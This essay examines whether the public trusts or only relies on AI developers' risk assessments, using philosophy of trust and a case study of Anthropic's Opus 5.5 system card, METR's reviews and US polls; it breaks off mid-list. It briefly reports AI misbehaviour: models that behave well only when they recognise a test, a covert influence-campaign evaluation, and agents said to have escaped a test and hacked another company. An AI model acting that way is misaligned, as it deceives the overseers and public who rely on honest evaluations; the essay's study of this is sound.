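# Trust and mere reliance in the public's dependence on AI developers' risk assessments

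## What separates trusting someone from relying on them

To rely on someone or something is to act on the supposition that they will perform, for whatever reason, so people can rely on clocks and bridges as well as on one another. Trust is reliance plus a further element. Philosophers disagree about what that element is, but they mostly agree that someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, which surveys the debate, betrayal can even shatter the truster's self-respect.

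The distinction matters for advanced AI because the public learns much of what it knows about the dangers from the companies that build the systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually publish a system card with each new model. This report gives test results and the company's risk assessment, which is its judgement of how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The card is often based on a safety framework, the company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

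Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its new model poses a low risk of helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A woman with no training in biology and no access to the company's test records reads the claim, in the card or in a newspaper, and carries on as if it were true. Is she trusting the company, or only relying on it, as she relies on a train timetable?

How sure the woman feels does not determine whether she trusts the company or merely relies on it. Richard Holton, whose account of reliance many writers on trust have adopted, holds that relying on an event requires only planning around the supposition that it will happen. A person can do that despite having doubts, or because she has no better option. Practical reasons like this can justify reliance, but they do not support trust in the same way, a puzzle that *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* takes up.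 The woman's lack of any other source is a good reason to rely on the company's assessment, but it gives her no reason to trust the company.

In everyday English, "trust" can mean little more than reliance. People say they trust the ice to hold their weight, or trust a colleague who always comes in early to be there to open the door. Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls this the predictive sense of the word. It involves only reliance and a favourable belief about the outcome, so a skater can be disappointed by the ice but not betrayed by it. Engineers often use the word in a similar way. According to *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025), the usual notion in technical fields is that people should trust a system if an evaluation study has certified that it reliably does what its designers meant it to do. Some philosophers also think that trusting someone is just judging that the danger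 of relying on them is low, whatever their reasons for performing. If they are right, the woman is asking the same kind of question about the developer as the skater asks about the ice, and a company's track record could answer it.

### Baier's distinction

Much of the case that trust takes more than prediction goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, in which she complained of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy. She thought the major moral theorists had written at length about promises and contracts between adults of roughly equal power but had neglected the trust that children place in parents, patients in surgeons, or anyone in a stranger on a dark street. Her emphasis on unequal power makes the essay a better guide than contract theory to the public's relationship with a large AI company, since most people affected by a frontier model have no contract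 with its developer.

Baier defines trust as reliance on another person's good will, meaning their concern for the truster or for what the truster cares about. She contrasts it with reliance on someone's dependable habits, on their fear or anger, or on any motive that has nothing to do with the person relying. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, counted on his regular habits to time their own. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed their trust, because he did not keep those habits for their sake. These other kinds of reliance can outlast trust. If a poisoner has tampered with food at the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go will still buy there, now counting on the security guard to frighten off the next attempt.

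She therefore first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". The truster leaves someone able to harm what the truster cares about and is confident that they will not do so. Without vulnerability, there would be nothing to trust anyone about. Without that confidence, a person who sees the danger and expects the worst depends on the other only for lack of alternatives, not out of trust.

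Baier adds in brackets that a lack of good will counts as well as ill will, and this addition is the important part for companies. Few readers of a system card fear that the developer wishes them harm, but they are exposed to the possibility that the people who decided what to test and publish did not much care whether the public got a true picture. On Baier's account, reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the developer's good will, or at least the absence of good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The second condition is much easier to meet, and a reader who knows little about a company may meet it through ignorance.

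Trust in this sense also involves giving up some vigilance. In *Trust*, a pair of lectures that develop the earlier account, Baier (1991) describes a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and has reliable spies. She has no doubts about his conduct, but she does not trust him. To trust someone, Baier says, is to give them discretion and "to delay the accounting for a while". The encyclopedia's survey adds that past some threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains another, the less she trusts them. A public that could inspect everything would need less trust and might be better off, so checking is not necessarily bad.

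Not every failure by a trusted party is a betrayal. Baier retells a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool, fails to catch him, and pulls him out coughing. The boy goes on trusting his father for the rest of his childhood. Baier finds this reasonable because the father meant well but misjudged what he could do, and incompetence is easier to mend than ill will. A developer's tests might similarly miss a dangerous ability. If the company looked hard and disclosed the error when it learned of it, readers of its risk assessment have grounds to think less of its competence. If it knew about the error and kept quiet, they have grounds to feel betrayed.

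Parents sometimes lend the family car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping that the gesture will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this unusual case therapeutic trust. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust always exposes the truster to betrayal, since the parents half expected the misuse. A government that accepts a company's voluntary safety policy in the hope that the company will come to live up to it would be doing much the same thing. If the hope fails, disappointment seems a more likely response than a feeling of betrayal.

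### What the public entrusts, and to whom

Baier restated the definition as a three-part formula: A trusts B with valued thing C. C is something A cares about and leaves within B's reach, and B has some discretion over how to look after it. People need help, she argues, because they cannot create or sustain most of what they value alone, and anyone close enough to help can also do damage. A seldom knows enough to give exact instructions, so she has to leave the method to B. Baier's householder trusts the municipal plumber to do "whatever is necessary and safe" to clear the drains because she doesn't know enough about plumbing to list the permissible methods.

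For the system card, A is a member of the public and B is the developer. C is harder to pin down. It could be her safety, so far as the model could affect it, since she leaves it to the company to build the model carefully and not to release it if it is too dangerous. It could also be her knowledge of how safe she is. A company can look after one and fail with the other: it might take great care over a model but publish a misleading account of it, or recklessly release a model with an honest card. The risk assessment concerns her knowledge, though that knowledge is worth having mostly for the sake of her safety.

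The developer has wide discretion over that knowledge. It chooses which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model, what result counts as worrying, which results to publish, and how to word the conclusion. The formula helps show where that discretion ends. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. However kind her intentions, she has acted in an untrustworthy way, because she has taken charge of something the parents did not hand over. A developer that softened its findings to spare the public alarm would be making the same mistake. But a developer can withhold some information without breaching trust. Baier allows that people can properly trust security officers without knowing what the officers know, and by the same reasoning a reader might accept that a company leaves out the details of a weapons test.

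Trusting someone with discretion also creates a particular vulnerability, because the truster may not notice harm when it happens and the trusted party can pass off neglect or malice as an honest judgement that turned out badly. Baier therefore holds that when we trust people with discretion, we also trust them not to mislead us about how they have used it. Trusting a published risk assessment consists almost entirely of trusting the company not to mislead us in this way, since the document is the company's own account of how it used its discretion.

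The woman who reads the card has to believe something on another's word because she cannot gather or judge the evidence herself. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, a term from Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which argued that such a belief can still be rational if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that any speaker may be mistaken or express herself badly, as well as lie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes trust in a speaker as optimism that she knows what she says or, more weakly, that she is telling the truth. A company could meet the weaker standard and fail the stronger one by sincerely reporting tests that were not good enough to support its conclusion.

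Epistemic dependence is the situation the woman is in, while trust and reliance are ways she might respond to it. She might trust the company, or rely on it warily, as people sometimes have to rely on those they distrust while keeping as safe a distance as they can. She might also refuse to act on its word. Since distrust is more than the absence of trust, she may also have no settled attitude towards the company, never having thought about it.

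Karen Jones objected that the formula leaves out a basic kind of trust that has no particular person or task as its object and that terrorist attacks tend to destroy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* lists later objections by Faulkner and by Domenicucci and Holton. Baier herself conceded that there are people one would not trust with anything, and that this refusal does not come from considering each good in turn. Someone who regards the whole AI industry that way will not ask whether a given company is reliable on biological risk but less so on cybersecurity. The formula is still useful for people who do make such distinctions, and for anyone who wants to say exactly what a company owes them.

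Talk of "trust in AI" often conflates the system with the company behind it. The philosopher Pepijn Al argues for keeping them apart in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* On Al's account, trusting someone signals to them that one is counting on them, and a trustworthy person treats that signal as an extra reason to act, though not always a decisive one. The signal carries more weight where people blame the untrustworthy. Trust can therefore reduce the vulnerability that makes it necessary. A car, by contrast, is no less likely to break down because its driver trusts it, and YouTube's recommendations do not improve when a viewer trusts them. A driver may feel like blaming Google Maps for a wrong route, but blame does not change how it behaves. Al concludes that people rely on AI systems and should reserve their trust, and their blame, for the developers and institutions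 behind them.

People speak sensibly of trusting dogs and courts, so the trusted party need not be human. Al agrees, since a dog can respond to its owner's trust, and so can an institution through the people who work there. In his view, a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if it delivered perfect care. By this standard, a developer could get every risk assessment right and still not be trustworthy.

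Kelp and Simion (2025) dispute the starting point. They argue that a thing's function determines what it should do, just as a heart should pump blood by beating within a certain range. AI systems also have functions, so in that sense they have obligations. This argument may well show that a system can fall short of a norm, but it does less to show that the failure wrongs anyone, since a failing heart does not betray the patient. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (Al, 2023) also limits its claim to "narrow AI systems", which do one kind of job, whereas frontier models are general-purpose. A chatbot's answer can change when a user types that a great deal depends on it, and whether that could ever count as responding to trust is a harder question than the one about the car.

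Someone who reads a system card relies on the model to behave roughly as the tests suggest, and she may also trust the company to have reported the results honestly. If the model then does something nobody foresaw, she can reasonably be disappointed in the model. Whether she also has a grievance against the company depends on what it knew and what it told her.

It remains unclear whether people can trust a company, as opposed to merely relying on it. Baier counted firms and nations among the parties that people trust, but did not argue for it. Katherine Hawley, whose work on trust is a main alternative to Baier's, was sceptical. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) reports that her chief reason was that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups as it does to persons. If she was right, the public can rely on a developer and be badly disappointed in it, but people who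 say the company betrayed them are speaking loosely about the individuals inside it. Al's hospital suggests an answer to Hawley, since its staff can take the patients' trust into account. A developer's staff can do the same for the public, though much then depends on whether those who notice the public's reliance have any say over what the company publishes.

### Is good will the right mark?

Good will is the most contested part of Baier's account. Critics have argued that people can rely on someone's good will without trusting them, and can trust someone without assuming they have good will.

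Holton's confidence trickster is the standard example of someone who relies on another person's good will without trusting her. He counts on his victim's good will because a kind victim is more likely to hand over the money. Zac Cogley amends the good-will account by requiring the truster to believe that the other party owes her good will, which the trickster does not believe of his victim. Jones pointed to people whose benevolence one can count on but whose values are too far from one's own for trust. This objection has some force for AI companies. A reader might grant that a developer's leaders sincerely want the technology to benefit everyone and still not trust their assessment of a model, because they will take risks to get those benefits that she would refuse to take.

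Unwelcome trust raises another difficulty. People sometimes object to being trusted, as when an acquaintance starts to treat them as a close friend. They mind being counted on, since they would hardly object to the other person's high opinion of their good will. Similarly, a developer might wish its readers well and still not want them to treat a system card as a guarantee. The idea of good will doesn't determine whether readers who do so anyway have a claim on the developer.

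The case of the decent stranger supports the opposite objection, that trust does not require believing the other person cares about you. Someone who asks a passer-by the way in a foreign city trusts him not to misdirect her, and it is enough that he is committed to ordinary decency. This seems the most serious of the objections when applied to the public and a company. The woman with the system card has no reason to think that anyone at the developer has her in mind. If she trusts the assessment, it may be because she thinks the scientists who ran the tests would not put their names to a false result. She could have the same confidence in their integrity even if they had never thought about the public.

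Baier's defenders can broaden good will to include conscientiousness of this kind. Jones once did so, but later worried that the broadened notion covered any positive motive, whether or not it was directed at the truster. Baier's account remains appealing because it directly explains why betrayal hurts: we learn that the other person did not care. Rival accounts have to explain that hurt in some other way.

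On Hawley's commitment account, to trust someone is to rely on them to meet a commitment one believes they have, whatever their motive for meeting it. On Jones's later view, a trustworthy party treats the fact that others are counting on it as a reason to do what they are counting on it to do. Russell Hardin explained trustworthiness as encapsulated interest, meaning that the trusted party makes the truster's interests part of its own because it wants the relationship to last. Baier had already allowed that a shopkeeper can be concerned with profit and still have real good will. Holton defined trust by the truster's attitude, as relying on someone while being ready to feel betrayed by them. That readiness belongs with the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, through which people hold others answerable for their conduct. Philosophers have not agreed on any of these accounts,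 and some have concluded that trust comes in several forms with no single distinguishing feature.

The disagreement matters less in practice than it may seem, because the accounts concern different facts about a company, and those facts can be investigated separately. Baier also proposed a test that does not require settling the question of motive. A relationship of trust is morally decent, she suggested, if it could survive each side's knowing what the other relies on to keep it going. Reliance on another's professional pride or concern for a common good usually survives such knowledge and may grow stronger, while reliance on another's ignorance or gullibility does not survive it. If a developer counted on the public never reading past the summary of a system card, the relationship would fail the test as soon as readers found out, even if every sentence in the card were true.

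Five questions follow for any company whose risk assessments the public depends on.

- Does the public accept its vulnerability to the company? People who know that they depend on a developer and are confident in it have accepted something. Those who have never noticed the dependence may trust without knowing it, as Baier allowed, while those who notice it and fear the worst are merely stuck with it.
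- Can the company betray the public? That takes more than being wrong. It has to be the kind of party that can answer for its conduct, and the failure has to be a wrong done to those who trusted it.
- Why does the company perform? An honest risk assessment may come from concern for the public, from professional integrity, from commercial interest or from fear of a penalty, and on some accounts only part of that list is compatible with trust.
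- Has the company committed itself to anything, in terms definite enough for an outsider to tell whether it has kept its word?
- Has it accepted the public's reliance? Baier thought that trust is proper only if the trusted party has had some chance to take it on or turn it down, and to warn people off if it does not want to be counted on.

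## What a reader of a safety report takes on the developer's word

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), the company makes three judgements that concern people who may never use the model. It judges that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its makers did not intend, is "low", and that the model falls short of the company's threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons. It also reports that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development.

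A person can learn from a company by taking its word, looking at its evidence, or running her own test. Anyone who doubts a manufacturer's claim that a kettle boils in two minutes can time it. The woman from the previous section can test very little of what a system card claims. She can read the evidence, but most of it reaches her as the company's description of its own tests, so she learns from it only if she already takes the company's word that the tests went as described.

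### Who can check what

| Judgement | A lay reader can check | An outside expert can check | Rests on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk is "low" | The wording of the verdict, and whether it has changed since earlier cards | Whether the published argument holds together; how the released model behaves in the expert's own tests | What happened in training; what internal monitoring caught; whatever the company left out of the public version |
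| The model falls short of the novel-weapons threshold | How the company defines the threshold; which safeguards it says it applies | Whether the described tests are hard enough; some biology tasks on the released model | Results from versions without safeguards; the judgement that the model's remaining weaknesses are disqualifying |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling of research speed | Whether the claim fits what the company says elsewhere | The trend in public models' test scores; internal records, if the company opens them | Scores of unreleased models; how much of any speed-up is due to AI |

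The misalignment verdict refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a longer document from the month before, which builds its case from eight numbered claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. A patient lay reader can follow the outline of this argument and read the limitations that Anthropic lists, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This limitation is serious because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce reassuring results. An outside expert could look for such behaviour in the released model. But part of the case relies on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and on how it trained these ones, which outsiders can't reproduce.

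The clearest definition of the weapons threshold is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model it released three weeks earlier. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but held this "with some uncertainty". It argues that Opus 5.5 also falls short, largely because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that the company thought had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anyone who doubts the earlier judgement should therefore doubt this one too. The woman can't settle the matter with a test of her own, because she wouldn't know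 what a dangerous answer looked like and the version she can use has safeguards meant to stop it from giving one.

Outsiders have examined the claim about research speed more closely than any other. Before the release, Anthropic gave programming access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) describes an unpaid agreement under which it had access for ten business days and tested the model on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. METR was asking whether AI had dramatically accelerated the company's research. It did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's statement that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination" may be accurate, but a quick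 reader could take it to mean that METR had confirmed the determination.

Six weeks later METR published a much fuller inquiry, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had opened internal data and made staff available for interviews. METR concluded that AI was speeding up the company's work substantially. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in a newer system card, for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that the company has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

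METR's findings do not show that the September claim was false. Anthropic's claim was about acceleration caused by AI, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times, which is below the threshold. But METR also said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were nearer 3, and with the same share, AI alone would have raised the pace to 2.6 times, well above the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to the commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post about recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. The answer depends heavily on data from unreleased models, which the woman with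 the system card could not get in September.

The reader still doesn't have most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that it removed a majority of what the group had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. He may be right, but the redactions mean that the public now takes METR's word for what the evidence shows.

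### Hardwig's case for deferring

Much of a system card is beyond a lay reader's power to check, but Hardwig's 1985 argument suggests that she can still be rational in believing it. He began with his own beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He had no evidence for any of them, and he could imagine gathering it for one but not for all.

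Hardwig considers an expert who has evidence for a claim and a layperson who has none. He argues that if the layperson has good reasons to think the expert has carried out the inquiry the claim requires, she has a good reason to believe the claim. He finds this reason odd because it is not evidence that the claim is true. For example, a newspaper reader who finds out that Anthropic has a case for thinking that Opus 5.5 is safe learns that its researchers have looked into the question, but this doesn't make the case any stronger.

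A layperson may lack the training to do the expert's inquiry herself, as well as the time, and she may lack the talent to acquire that training. She may be unable to judge whether the expert's reasons are good, or even to understand them. Hardwig thinks it can still be rational for her to believe what the expert says, and his main argument is that denying this has absurd consequences. In any complex society, more is known than one person could ever learn. If believing on authority were irrational, most of what people believe would be irrational, and a society would become less rational as its knowledge grew.

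He then argues against the idea that a responsible person thinks for herself. Someone who tried to do this about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. If the woman spent a weekend with the system card and made her own estimate of the risk of misalignment, it would probably be worse than the estimate of the people who ran the tests, and she would be less rational for preferring it. She can raise objections with the experts, but only they can judge whether the objections are good. She can also ask a different expert, but she would still depend on experts, through a longer chain. She would have good reasons to believe that METR has good reasons to believe that Anthropic has good reasons for its claims.

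Hardwig's layperson can't see the evidence for the claim, but her trust need not be blind, because she can look at the expert. He allows her to refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. Logic textbooks often treat such attacks on the speaker as a fallacy, but Hardwig points out that they matter much more to laypeople than to fellow experts. Other physicists can test a biased physicist's arguments, so he won't fool them for long, whereas a layperson can only judge the physicist himself.

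This exception could apply to Anthropic, which earns money by releasing models and was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR's researchers were at work. But an interest in the outcome doesn't seem enough to cancel the duty to defer. If it were, nobody would have to defer to any AI developer about its own products. Patients defer to surgeons who earn fees from operating, although they may want a second opinion. A more sensible response to an expert with a stake in the outcome is to believe their bad news more readily than their good news. The verdict of "low" is itself partly bad news, since Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in July.

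Experts also depend on one another, as Hardwig illustrates with a physics paper that had 99 authors. The experimenters examined about two and a half million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted, and many of the 99 could not have explained how a given number in the paper was produced. System cards are probably similar. The one for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers biology, hacking, honesty and the model's welfare. It is hard to believe that any single employee could vouch for all of it first-hand. When Anthropic concludes that a risk is low, the employees who wrote that conclusion were largely taking their colleagues' word for it.

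Hardwig drew a stronger conclusion from such cases in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), arguing that trust is often more basic than evidence and must be at least partly blind. Scientists who work in teams cannot fully check one another's results, so what they know rests partly on their colleagues' characters. A good colleague has to be truthful, competent and conscientious, and has to know the limits of her knowledge.

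### What a layperson can find out about the expert

Alvin Goldman thought this too pessimistic. In *Experts* (2001) he listed five sources of evidence that a layperson can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. They are the arguments each side offers, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by people who can judge expertise (including formal qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A system card provides a little evidence of each kind.

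Goldman thought a novice could watch a debate and notice who answered the other side's objections and who kept dodging them, even though he didn't expect her to weigh the technical arguments directly. A system card presents only the developer's side, so readers of the Opus 5.5 card had nothing like a debate to follow until November, when METR published its assessment along with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A lay reader can see what the disagreement is about, but not most of the evidence she would need to judge who is right.

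METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and that agreement is worth a good deal. But Goldman warns that additional opinions add weight only if they are to some degree independent. A disciple who believes whatever his guru tells him adds nothing by agreeing. METR's dissent over the threshold shows that it doesn't simply defer to Anthropic, but its data came from Anthropic, so an error or omission in the data would mislead both. Anthropic's Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. It is hard to know how much weight to give an AI's opinion of its developer's case that AIs like it are safe, and a cautious reader will give it very little.

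**Appraisals by others.** A patient can check that her doctor has a licence, but assessing the risks of frontier models is too new a trade to have a long-established qualification like that. A doctorate in biology is little evidence that someone can tell when a language model is hiding what it can do. The woman could look for the opinions of people who read such documents closely. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of the company after reading the August report, partly because it had disclosed alarming things it did not have to. But even his good opinion depended on the company's candour, since he held it only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

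The layperson is best placed to judge the developer's interests, because she needs no technical knowledge to see that a company gains from releasing its product. It is less clear what she should conclude from this. The gain gives the company a reason to understate the risks, but it doesn't show that the company has done so, and a developer with a reputation for care also has something to lose if it is caught.

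**Track record.** Goldman observed that laypeople can sometimes verify an expert's claim later, even if they could not judge it when it was made. Most people cannot calculate when an eclipse will occur, for example, but they can see whether it happens on the predicted day. The research-speed claim is somewhat similar, and METR's work partly tests it. The verdict on misalignment is different because a company can be badly wrong about a small probability of disaster for years without anything happening. Suppose it releases ten models. If each has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none does is about 90%. If each has a 5% risk, the chance is still about 60%. Ten releases without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of which figure was right.

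Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, relied on the company's assessment that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. By 1 September the company had raised its risk rating to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Critics will say that the July rating was overconfident, while defenders will say that a company willing to mark itself down in public has earned some belief in its ratings. Both have a point, and a layperson has no good way to decide how much weight to give each.

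Goldman's sources of evidence show that deference need not be completely blind. But they help most when several experts have separate access to the facts, and nearly all the facts in a safety report come from one company.

### The value judgement in "low"

A reader who was certain that Anthropic had run every test well and reported the results honestly would still be taking something on its word, because calling a risk low is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

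Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner made the classic argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner held that we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

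Anthropic had to decide how strict to make the filters that block dangerous requests to Opus 5.5. A stricter filter stops more attackers but also turns away more people doing legitimate security work. Anthropic chose to err on the strict side while it worked on reducing false alarms. Testing can measure how many people in each group a given setting blocks, but it can't determine how many legitimate users it is acceptable to block in order to stop one attacker.

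The decision to release a model has the same structure, which some invented numbers make easier to see. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let B be the benefit forgone by withholding a model that is in fact safe, and H the net loss from releasing one that is in fact dangerous. Releasing gains B with probability 1 − *p* and loses H with probability *p*, so it beats withholding on average when

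(1 − *p*)B > *p*H, which is the same as *p* < B/(B + H).

Suppose two people study the same tests and agree that the probability *p* that a model is dangerous is 2%. The first thinks releasing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as withholding a safe one. With B at 1 and H at 9, her limit for *p* is 10%, so she releases the model, for an expected gain of 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80. The second thinks it would be 99 times as bad. His limit is 1%, so he withholds the model, since he would expect a loss of 1.00 from releasing it (0.98 − 1.98). She might well write "low" in the system card, and he would object, though neither has misread the evidence.

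The disagreement about harm affects the decision only when the probability falls between their two limits. If both put the probability at one in ten thousand, both would release, and if both put it at 50%, neither would. But the hard cases may well fall between the limits, and a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether hers is one of them. She also has reason to wonder whose losses were counted in H. A company collects much of the benefit of a release, while people who never bought anything from it would bear much of the harm of a catastrophe. A company that counted only its own losses would set a higher limit than the public would choose, even if its science were flawless.

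Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. A developer could follow this advice by publishing "2%" instead of "low". That would be an improvement, since the man with the 1% limit would at least know that he disagreed. But it would not remove the value judgements, because some of them are made before anyone has a number to report.

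In one test in the Mythos 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic measured how well a version of the model trained only to be helpful could run a covert influence campaign. This version scored in the range that the company associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and its targets were simulated people. Those reasons are respectable, but someone more worried about missing a manipulative model than about raising a false alarm could have counted the same score as a warning.

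Torsten Wilholt argued in *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013) that relying on a scientist's result involves relying on her to have struck an acceptable balance between the different ways of being wrong. Other people usually can't see how she struck it. He thought research communities deal with this partly through shared conventions, such as the customary level of statistical significance. The conventions may be arbitrary, but they let everyone judge roughly how cautious a researcher was in reaching a published result, and they make it harder for her to bend her standards towards the answer she wants.

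Readers of system cards have less of this protection. Anthropic set the thresholds in the Opus 5.5 card itself, and in the August Risk Report it lists updates to two of them, those for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons for both changes. But a reader who wants to know whether the model would have passed under the earlier wording has to compare the two versions, then ask the company, or someone it has given access, what the tests would have shown.

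### Depending on a company without trusting it

In this case, a lay reader who wants an informed view on any of the three judgements has to take much on Anthropic's word, and outside experts have to take some of it too. If Hardwig is right, this epistemic dependence can be rational. But it exposes the reader to false or careless reporting, and also to honest reporting by people who weigh her safety differently than she would.

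None of this shows that she trusts the company. Hardwig's rule requires only good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, and someone could have those without trust in Baier's sense. An insurer might use the system card to price a policy, believing it because he thinks lying would hurt Anthropic more than it helped, since staff might talk and rivals would be eager to expose it. He depends on the card as much as the woman does, and his reasons may be better than hers. But if the card turned out to be false, he would be disappointed rather than betrayed, because he was counting on the company's fear of exposure, much as Baier's shoppers counted on the security guard.

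The value judgement brings dependence closer to trust, since no test of the model could show whether the company gave enough weight to the woman's losses. She might accept its verdict because she believes that the people there care what happens to the public, in which case she would be relying on their good will. She might instead accept it because she expects courts and customers to punish a company that got the balance wrong, or because she has no other verdict to go by. She would then be relying on the same company for the same information, and exposed to the same harm, without trusting it. Somebody has to ask people what they expect of the companies to find out which of these describes the public.

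## What opinion surveys show about trust in AI companies

Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI companies, and the answers are mostly unfavourable. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% said they had little or no confidence that US companies could develop AI responsibly. However, Pew took some of its figures on attitudes from earlier polls.

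A Reuters/Ipsos poll questioned 1,277 US adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Over the summer before the poll, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, and a researcher at Anthropic had publicly resigned, fearing that AI could wipe out humanity. Some of the worry may fade as these events leave the news. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same week, in which people tended not to think that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves.

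Gallup and Bentley University have asked a related question since 2023: "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *More Americans trust businesses to use AI*). It covers businesses in general, most of which only use AI that others built. Among 3,007 adults surveyed between 5 and 12 May 2025, 3% answered "a lot", 28% "some", 41% "not much" and 28% "not at all" (Gallup, 2025). The combined share answering "a lot" or "some" was 31%, up from 21% in 2023. It fell back to 27% in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

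Surveys show that the American public has little confidence in AI developers, but this does not establish whether people trust them in the sense that makes betrayal possible. That depends on why people expect a company to perform, which pollsters rarely ask about.

### What the questions measure

Suppose a pollster puts Gallup's question to two people who believe system cards. One is the insurer from the previous section, who thinks a company would lose more than it gained by lying. The other is a woman who thinks the company's staff care what happens to the public. Both could answer "some", because both expect responsible conduct. Their answers would not show why they expect it, which is the difference that matters to Baier. Pew's measure of confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly has the same limitation.

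The Reuters/Ipsos finding concerns how well the companies have looked after people's safety so far, not how honest they have been about it. A developer could have weak safeguards and say so openly, and a reader might then sensibly trust what it says about the danger but not trust it to keep her safe. None of these surveys asked whether people believe what the companies tell them about the dangers, so they are only indirect evidence of trust in a risk assessment.

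An older survey came closer to measuring good will. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 US adults surveyed by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group. The survey ran between May and July 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and used three questions to measure trust in the industry.

- The first asked how far people trusted companies, as one of the parts that make up AI systems, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The average was 3.42.
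- The second asked whether they trusted that the creators of large language models, with OpenAI and GPT-4 as the example, "put safety over profits". According to *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the results, 23% did, 29% were not sure and 49% did not.
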